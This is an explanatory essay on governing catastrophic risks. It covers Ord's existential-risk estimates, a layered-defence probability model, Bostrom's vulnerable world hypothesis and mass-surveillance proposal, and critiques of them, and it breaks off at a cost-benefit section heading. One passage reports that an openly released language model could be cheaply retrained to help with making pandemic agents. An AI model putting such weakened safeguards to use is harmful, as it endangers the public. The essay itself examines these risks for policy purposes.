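# Designing institutions that lower catastrophic risks from technology and preserve what people value

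## Why can lowering catastrophic risk endanger what people value?

The governance of catastrophic risk is the branch of policy, law and political theory that deals with events severe enough to damage the whole world or end human history. Nuclear weapons made the subject urgent in the twentieth century, and engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence are now concerns too. Much of the literature is about how to make such events less likely. A harder question is what people would lose through the safeguards, because several of the strongest work by watching people, withholding knowledge or concentrating power.

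A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event, such as another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, that seriously damages human welfare across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, such as from a virus that kills everyone, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Tail risk is the risk of outcomes that are improbable but so severe that they can account for most of the expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2024 update of his book on existential risk, gives an example from climate science. For decades the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming, with about a two-thirds chance that the true figure was in that range. That left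 roughly a 17 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk from climate change came from that possibility. The panel has since narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4°C, which makes the extreme cases less likely.

An institution here means any lasting set of rules, offices and practices that shapes what people do. The World Health Organization is one, and so is a law that requires laboratories to insure against accidents. A valued good is anything a society has reason to keep, such as a free press, a language or a species of whale.

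### Why an inescapable tyranny belongs on the list

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. The reasoning is that extinction takes away everything later generations could have done, as well as the lives of the people who die. A worldwide regime that nobody could leave, reform or outlive would also take away nearly all of that future, while leaving people alive to endure it.

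An ordinary dictatorship is terrible, but dictatorships fall, and other countries go on without them. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias cites North Korea as arguably a real example of what Ord calls an enforced dystopia, one that only some of the people living under it want. But North Korea is one country. For a dystopia to be an existential catastrophe, it would need that kind of control everywhere, with nowhere outside it from which change could come.

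Philosophers have not settled on an exact definition of existential catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the candidates, which differ over whether to judge a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects at the time, and over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. For example, a world tyranny that looked permanent but collapsed after three centuries could count as an existential catastrophe under a definition based on prospects but not under one based on outcomes.

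Once tyranny is counted as an existential risk, a safeguard that restricts liberty may also add to existential risk, so the problem is more than a trade-off between safety and liberty.

### One case: an engineered virus

Suppose a government wants to lower the chance that somebody releases an engineered virus, by malice or by accident.

Secrecy can lower catastrophic risk but also endanger what people value. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) points out that restricting access to dangerous information may prevent many risks from malicious groups at once, whatever their targets. But a rule that keeps a method from terrorists also keeps it from virologists who would have found an error in it or used it to design a vaccine. Knowledge or equipment that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use. Letting a laboratory keep its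 methods secret also makes it easier for the laboratory to hide accidents.

Some forms of surveillance intrude on privacy much more than others. Ord describes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample and matches it against known organisms. Technicians could run it on sewage or on air from an airport's ventilation, and spot a new pathogen by the exponential growth of an unfamiliar sequence, possibly before anyone shows symptoms. This intrudes very little on privacy, but it detects the pathogen only after its release. To prevent the release, officials would need information about people, including who is buying which equipment and perhaps who is reading and saying what.

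Limits on research can reduce the risk of accidents as well as deliberate misuse. In gain-of-function research, scientists make an existing pathogen deadlier or more transmissible to study it. Ord thinks the record of laboratory escapes is much worse than people realise, and in 2024 he described credible investigations as about evenly split on whether Covid-19 began with one. A ban would remove that source of danger, but scientists would lose whatever they might have learned from the experiments and some of their freedom to choose their questions.

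All of these measures work less well if one country applies them and its neighbour doesn't, which is the argument for a single central authority that can inspect and close laboratories anywhere. But each people would then lose control over its own laws, and countries would lose the chance to try different policies and learn from each other's mistakes. If the central authority makes bad policy, every country is subject to it. Ord had a very high opinion of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the pandemic, but came to think that neither had lived up to it. One explanation he passes on is that their skills had declined over decades of disuse.

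Any one of these measures might be worth its drawbacks. But together, under the control of one institution, they are roughly what a government would want if it meant never to lose power. Some protections don't create this danger. Better ventilation and germicidal light in shared buildings, for example, would slow almost any airborne disease while requiring very little of the people inside.

### Goods that matter for their effects, and goods that matter in themselves

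How much a loss matters depends on whether people valued what was lost for its effects or in itself. If open publication is valuable only because it speeds up useful discovery, then replacing it with a secrecy rule that speeds up discovery more involves no loss. But someone who thinks people have a claim not to be watched at home will count a camera in the kitchen as a loss even if nobody misuses the footage. Most of the goods at stake here are valued in both ways, which is one reason people who argue about them fail to address each other's points.

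Democracy is the clearest example of something people value that lowering catastrophic risk could endanger. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, by Porter and Gibbons, challenges the political philosopher John Rawls's view that justice requires an equal vote and equal access to office. Rawls asks which principles people would agree to if they had to choose ones they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would care greatly about existential risk, since no generation wants its predecessors to have gambled with its existence, and that nobody knows whether democracy keeps the risk lowest. One reason they give for doubt is that a single vote hardly ever decides anything, so voters have little incentive to study hard questions or reason carefully about them. Another is that politicians who need to win the next election favour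 visible benefits now and leave the burdens to people who cannot yet vote. Porter and Gibbons therefore argue that justice should allow experiments with some non-democratic systems.

This argument is about effects, and there is little evidence for or against it. Nobody can observe which political systems prevent extinction, so Porter and Gibbons infer it from how well systems handle complex and distant problems in general. They grant that today's democracies arguably outperform today's autocracies, but doubt that democratic institutions are the reason. *No Place to Hide*, a review of which places would best withstand a global catastrophe, lists more democratic government and lower inequality among the features that help.

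Rawls also argued that equal political standing supports citizens' self-respect. This argument comes much closer to valuing democracy in itself, because it holds whatever policies voters choose. Porter and Gibbons set it aside as beyond their scope, and claim only to have found a significant, perhaps not decisive, reason against requiring democracy. That caution seems right, because evidence about risk can show how much democracy reduces safety, if it does, but not that the reduction is too great to accept. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, observe that much of this literature rests on consequentialism, the view that outcomes alone decide what is right. Writers who start from that view will tend to notice goods valued for their results and undercount goods valued in themselves.

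### Three layers of defence

People usually have more options than accepting a particular safeguard or accepting the risk, because they can stop a catastrophe at more than one point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Response lowers the chance that one already under way becomes global. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Against the engineered virus, prevention might mean controls on dangerous methods, response might mean early detection and fast vaccines, and resilience might mean isolated communities with their own food.

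To cause extinction a threat has to get past all three, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or permanently prevents recovery. If we use invented numbers for the virus over a century, with c = 10 percent, g = 20 percent and e = 5 percent, then p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

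Halving any one of the three factors halves p, so the proportional change in a factor matters more than the number of percentage points. Cutting g by five points, from 20 to 15, lowers p by only a quarter, while cutting c by five points, from 10 to 5, halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should ask which factor can be halved the most times for a given amount of money. Sometimes spending on one layer would achieve nothing. A large asteroid strike, for example, would cause global damage almost at once, so g is close to 1 and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, though, the cheap improvements in any one of them run out, so a large enough budget is best spread across all three.

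The formula can help compare ways of lowering risk, though its inventors don't discuss this use. Suppose a society wants to cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,000. It can halve each factor once, or it can leave response and resilience alone and halve c three times, from 10 percent to 1.25 percent. Both reduce the risk equally, but the last few percentage points of prevention against a small group with a laboratory would likely require watching everybody, whereas food stores and vaccine factories mostly cost money. Still, people die in a catastrophe even if the later layers contain it, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call avoiding catastrophe altogether the most desirable outcome. *No Place to Hide* also finds conflicts within resilience, because many of the features that protect a place work against each other.

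The product is accurate only if its factors are conditional probabilities, as the word "given" in their definitions requires. Multiplying three separate averages is safe only if the layers fail independently, and often they won't. For example, the world might be equally likely to be in a cooperative state, where c, g and e are 2, 10 and 1 percent, or in a state of bitter rivalry, where they are 18, 30 and 9 percent. The averages are still 10, 20 and 5 percent, and multiplying them gives a risk of 0.001. But the true risk is the average of the two states' products, about 0.0024, or 1 in 410. It is more than twice as high because the catastrophes happen mostly in the state of rivalry, where all three probabilities are higher.

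Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such shared causes risk factors. Their small-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway on Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the congestion had blocked the separate routes that normally kept taxiing aircraft away from those taking off. Layers can also interfere with each other directly. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic may also slow research on a treatment.

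The formula also counts only extinction; Cotton-Barratt and colleagues exclude other existential catastrophes. Under it, a measure that lowered p would count as pure gain even if it made permanent tyranny more likely.

### Why protection has to last

Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, a figure he repeats in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. If the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of surviving n centuries would be (5/6)ⁿ. That chance falls to one half when n = ln 2 / ln(6/5) ≈ 3.8, or after about 380 years. The table shows how different kinds of protection would change the odds.

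| Risk per century | Survive 100 years | Survive 500 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 throughout | 83% | 40% | 16% |
| Zero for one century, then 1 in 6 | 100% | 48% | 19% |
| 1 in 12 throughout | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 throughout | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A safeguard that eliminates the risk for a century and then lapses raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years from 16 to 19 percent. A safeguard that only halves the risk, but lasts the full thousand years, raises it to 42 percent.

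Even a 1 in 100 risk of existential catastrophe per century is too high for the very long run. Humanity needs what Ord calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. The forum post *What is existential security* sets out his arithmetic. At a constant risk of 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the risks from all centuries would add up to only 10 percent, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90 percent. The post adds that the risk doesn't strictly have to keep falling. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years.

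All of this depends on the starting figure, which is a disputed judgement because there is no sample of civilisations from which to calculate a failure rate. Ord warns that his numbers are not completely objective or precise, and that each estimate for a particular risk could easily be three times too high or too low. Applied to the total, that range would put the halfway point anywhere between one century and about twelve. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds even a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject. He also notes that it is unclear which kinds of AI catastrophe are included in the largest estimate, about 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence". Ord puts nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, so most of the 1 in 6 comes from dangers with no track record.

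The review *Extinction of the human species* finds that outside threats such as asteroids are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. It concludes that how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could do so is unclear, but that these dangers amply justify prevention on other grounds. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per century, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would take about 69,000 years to reach 50%, and most of the urgency would disappear. Risk estimates also change with events and new evidence. In 2024 Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He distinguished dangers that people had reduced from those they had learned were smaller than feared.

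The dispute doesn't change the comparison between the rows of the table. Over a long enough period, any constant risk that is not tiny makes catastrophe almost certain. This sharpens the conflict with what people value, because safeguards have to last. People will put up with a curfew for a month, but a safeguard that has to work for thousands of years burdens everyone who lives in them. The features that would make it hard to dismantle would also make it hard to escape if the wrong people took control of it. Ord suggests fairly gentle measures, such as a better understanding of the risks, more patience, and institutions to manage them, all of which could keep lowering the danger without requiring ever greater effort. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher of existential risk, has argued that some technologies might require far stronger policing and world governance to keep people safe.

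## Does dangerous technology call for mass surveillance and world government?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it, and they won't be able to un-invent the technology.

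### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which powers both reactors and bombs. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal placed between two sheets of glass.

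Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Banning the materials wouldn't have worked either, because glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, governments would have turned to police raids on homes, paid informants, and execution on the spot for people who kept forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

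The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the energy in a nuclear weapon is cheap. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices. The obstacle to building a weapon is getting the plutonium or uranium, a chokepoint that governments can guard, and the next dangerous technology may not have a similar chokepoint.

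### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition, which we live in now, has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, and it has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have very diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic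 residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting more than a decade. Fifteen percent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza.

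Bostrom deliberately sets the bar for devastation below extinction because he wants to know when the present condition becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government. He thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. But the lower bar means that many of the events he counts as devastation are ones humanity could recover from, unlike a permanent worldwide tyranny.

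### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Easy nuclear weapons are the standard example. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if a single attack does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

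In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a world in which missile submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacks first survives, so each has to fear that the other is about to attack. In reality, by the mid-1960s both superpowers could keep nuclear missiles on submarines that were very hard to find, so neither could expect to destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack.

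In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful. Bostrom's example is a planet several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, where ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing raise the temperature by 15 or 20°C.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody wanted and that better cooperation would not have prevented. For example, a physics experiment might start a reaction that converts the whole planet into "strange matter". Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. However, before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would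 contribute nothing.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

He counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so halting technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He considers this unrealistic and thinks the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support limited restrictions, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, and slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. But these measures only gain time to develop a good defence, and the danger will remain if attack stays easier than defence.

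Changing people's motives would also do little about Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take thousands of people with bombs or one person with a virus. Suppose there are 8,000 destroyers, and the number it takes is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Reducing the 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number it takes is between 4,000 and 8,000. Given that 8,000 would have been enough, the probability of that is

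log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent, which is in the middle of Bostrom's range.

Greater altruism wouldn't do much about Type-2b vulnerabilities either. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income, and civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 percent, that would prevent collapse only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent. He is more hopeful about Type-2a, because only a few states would have to change. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the superpowers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

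That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is a destroyer whom no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each killed 150,000 people, they would reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, the remaining 80 would each have to kill 15 million. Good but imperfect policing might therefore prevent devastation from bombs that destroy one city at a time.

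Policing would not be enough against a virus that needs only one release. If each of the 8,000 would-be destroyers makes one attempt, and the police stop each attempt independently with probability q, the chance that they stop them all is q⁸⁰⁰⁰. Even if q is 99.9 percent, that chance is only about 1 in 3,000. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping every attempt, the police could miss no more than about 1 in 800,000. The figure of one in a million is a guess, and many people with the motive would lack the skill. But even with 800 destroyers, the police could miss only about 1 attempt in 80,000 to have the same chance of stopping them all.

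Policing doesn't solve every kind of problem, as the table shows.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nuclear weapons) | Essential | Essential if some states won't police their own citizens |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | Little direct use, and might make conflict worse | Essential |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Usually unnecessary, since states can punish polluters afterwards | Essential if some states leave the effort to others |
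| Type-0 (strange matter) | Little use | Little use, since even a united world would go ahead |

The bottom row follows from Bostrom's definition of an accident. He claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

A virus that one person could use to kill billions would require both mass surveillance and world government. Bostrom argues that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent its release, which might include continuous surveillance of its citizens. He compares a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, however well run it was otherwise. He adds that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, a superpower dominant enough to impose the safeguards on everyone else would suffice.

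### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", an Orwellian name he says he chose on purpose, around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI uses to classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the AI alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

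Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could monitor the entire world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. This is roughly right. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 percent of that year's world GDP of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The share was under 1 percent only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and puts world GDP above $130 trillion. But $140 is a price Bostrom thinks falling technology costs might reach, not an estimate of what the system would cost today.

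On this budget, software would also have to make almost every decision about whether somebody looked suspicious. One percent of world GDP could employ about 1 percent of the world's people if each were paid the average output per head. Even if the cameras and computers were free, that would mean only about one freedom officer for every hundred people, and with a 40-hour week only one on duty for every 400 or so.

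Bostrom also discusses locking people up on weak evidence before they act. In his scenario where nuclear weapons are easy to make, he expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

### Why not wait until the danger is visible?

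Bostrom argues that if we wait for a black ball to appear before building mass surveillance or world government, it could be too late. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and scrapping most of the weapons would have saved a great deal of money, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Treaties can take decades to agree, and a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. But a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments could then have only days or even hours to respond.

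One possibility is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of control ready for use by whoever gains access to it. He suggests that the design could require several independent parties to approve its use, but he leaves open how likely this is to work. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if it kept a frightened government from building a worse system in a crisis.

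This is a reasonable argument, but the risk from a system on standby would accumulate every year. Nobody has reliable numbers, but suppose for illustration that each year there were a 1 in 2,000 chance that somebody used the system to take permanent control of the world. Over a century the chance would be about 5 percent. If the chance of a Type-1 black ball in that century were also 5 percent, the system would be at least as likely to cause a permanent tyranny as to prevent a devastation.

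Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. People who know that everything is on the record might also become guarded and bland. He accepts that a world government could reduce useful competition between states and give the world a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, there might be no country left in which to try something better. He also lists benefits beyond preventing devastation, including less crime, fewer wars and more trade.

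Bostrom declines to say which side outweighs the other. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis provides a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh. He says that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It must also depend on how much of the danger these powers would remove and how much they would add, and he grants in a note that they could increase the total danger.

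### Is there any sign of a black ball?

The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In November 2018 he replied to a draft of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that people in the technology industry kept warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but nobody had shown him data showing this. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. It rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

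This evidence bears more on how soon a black ball might appear than on whether one exists. The atomic bomb did not come from gradual improvements in explosives, and it surprised people who knew explosives well. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and insisted, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Nobody there has seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the planet alight. Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how people could live in a vulnerable world without any sign of it.

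Some evidence since then suggests that dangerous knowledge is becoming cheaper to obtain. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that for a few hundred dollars, someone could retrain an openly released language model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. This doesn't show that an amateur could follow the model's advice successfully, and it isn't the kind of long-run data that Hanson wanted.

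Nielsen calls the opposite view the friendly world hypothesis. In a friendly world, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He held this view implicitly for most of his life, and thinks that many people who work on technology assume it without argument. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both cover every technology that anyone might ever invent. There are also many intermediate cases. A world where technology would probably kill 20 percent of humanity but almost certainly not end civilisation could be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's.

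Hanson also objected to Bostrom's method. He worried that extreme but unlikely scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance and says little about its disadvantages because he considers them well known. Hanson replied that there may be unfamiliar disadvantages too. That is a fair criticism of drawing policy from the paper alone, though Bostrom himself says that his argument is only one part of a full assessment.

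### Could a world state be the greater danger?

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that Bostrom's remedy could increase catastrophic risk, even setting aside its effect on freedom. States caused most of the past mass deaths that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. A government that watched everyone would face huge resistance, perhaps from more than 15 percent of humanity, and killing its opponents could itself cross the threshold. It would also want the most powerful weapons and AI to stay ahead of its opponents, which would give it a reason to look for black balls.

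Tabarrok also objects that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the answer to a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the world authority would forbid it. But governments already have the power to tax pollution within their borders, and many subsidise fossil fuels instead. A world government would face the same pressure from special interests.

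The historical killings show that states can cause devastation, but not how likely a world state would be to do so. A world state would also remove some of the rivalry between countries that makes a first strike tempting. Still, Tabarrok is right that Bostrom's argument depends on a government using its powers as intended, and Bostrom doesn't explain how to get such a government.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković worries that surveillance would create more destroyers, which would seem to justify still heavier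 surveillance. He wants research into how people become destroyers, and policies that reduce the appeal and power of totalitarian movements. His evidence is mostly the novel and scholarship on totalitarian regimes, not studies of people who have tried to commit mass murder.

On Bostrom's assumptions, the number of destroyers has little effect on the risk where policing is weak. If halving the number removes about 8 percent of the risk, doubling it adds only about 8 percent. Under nearly perfect policing, however, the risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that the police miss each one, so doubling the number of destroyers would double the risk. Ćirković's concern and the case for his remedy are therefore strongest in the world Bostrom describes.

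### Antidotes, maps and fragile societies

Tabarrok would rather speed up invention. A vaccine can be an antidote to an engineered virus, and he expects almost every black ball to have at least one antidote somewhere in the urn. When many people draw at once, they are more likely to find the antidote before the danger or at the same time, and drawing quickly shortens any gap between the two.

The first of these advantages is unlikely to be enough. If the balls come out in random order, each antidote has a one-half chance of coming before its black ball. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance that every antidote comes first is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. People would almost certainly have to live through a period of danger, so its length matters a lot. If they had a 90 percent chance of surviving each dangerous year, they would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five years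 and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten.

But inventing an antidote sooner only helps if people can use it sooner. Nielsen argues that defending against new threats often takes coordination across a whole society, which happens at the speed of institutions rather than technology. A laboratory might design a vaccine in days, for example, but factories still have to make billions of doses and people have to agree to take them.

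Ćirković questions why anyone should draw from the urn blindly. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the technology trees in strategy games, which would show what each invention depends on and where the dangerous branches are. Researchers could then leave the black balls in the urn. He compares this to how a mechanic can work out which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part in detail. He presents the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals rather than a rejection of them, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who calls it impossible.

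The comparison is optimistic, because mechanics have seen thousands of broken cars, whereas nobody has seen a black ball. A good map would also help someone looking for a weapon. Bostrom notes that research into risks can increase them by revealing dangerous information.

A society might also collapse without a black ball. Manheim (2020), in *The fragile world hypothesis*, argues that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility may be inevitable. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* gives the full claim that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Manheim treats this as a special case of a vulnerable world, but Bostrom's remedy would be hard to apply to it. Surveillance might catch someone building a bomb, but it might not help if a power failure,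 a bad harvest and a banking crisis made each other worse, because there might be no culprit to stop.

### How vulnerable is the world?

In 2026 Nielsen argued that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is, which changes over time, than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes that bioengineering has now plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups with far fewer resources.

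The answer also depends on ideas and institutions, because they influence which technologies people develop and how much damage those technologies can do. Fire is easy to start, and nobody has found a way to make matches that light only safe fires, so people have made their surroundings safer with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades. These measures make the world less vulnerable to arson, even though arson is just as easy to commit. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or over $900 per person, which is more than six times the price of Bostrom's freedom tag.

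If vulnerability is a matter of degree, measures that make the world only somewhat safer are still worth having. Bostrom himself suggests several, including background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely watched providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine. He warns that they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time. Nielsen also thinks surveillance is necessary, since it has been important in making fire, aviation and nuclear technology safer. But he wants systems that protect people's rights by design, without relying on a trusted authority, and he says nobody yet knows how to build them.

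## How much should a society give up to lower a small chance of disaster?

Bostrom's figure of $140 a year for a freedom tag covers only the equipment. To decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile, a government also has to weigh everything people would lose because of it against the danger it would remove. Cost-benefit analysis does this by converting gains and losses into money and adding them up. Since the Reagan administration, US agencies have had to use it for major regulations.

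A human life is the hardest thing to convert into money. Economists look at how much people will pay to reduce a small chance of dying. They ask people directly or infer the answer from choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for a dangerous job. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

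### The case for spending more, even if only living people count

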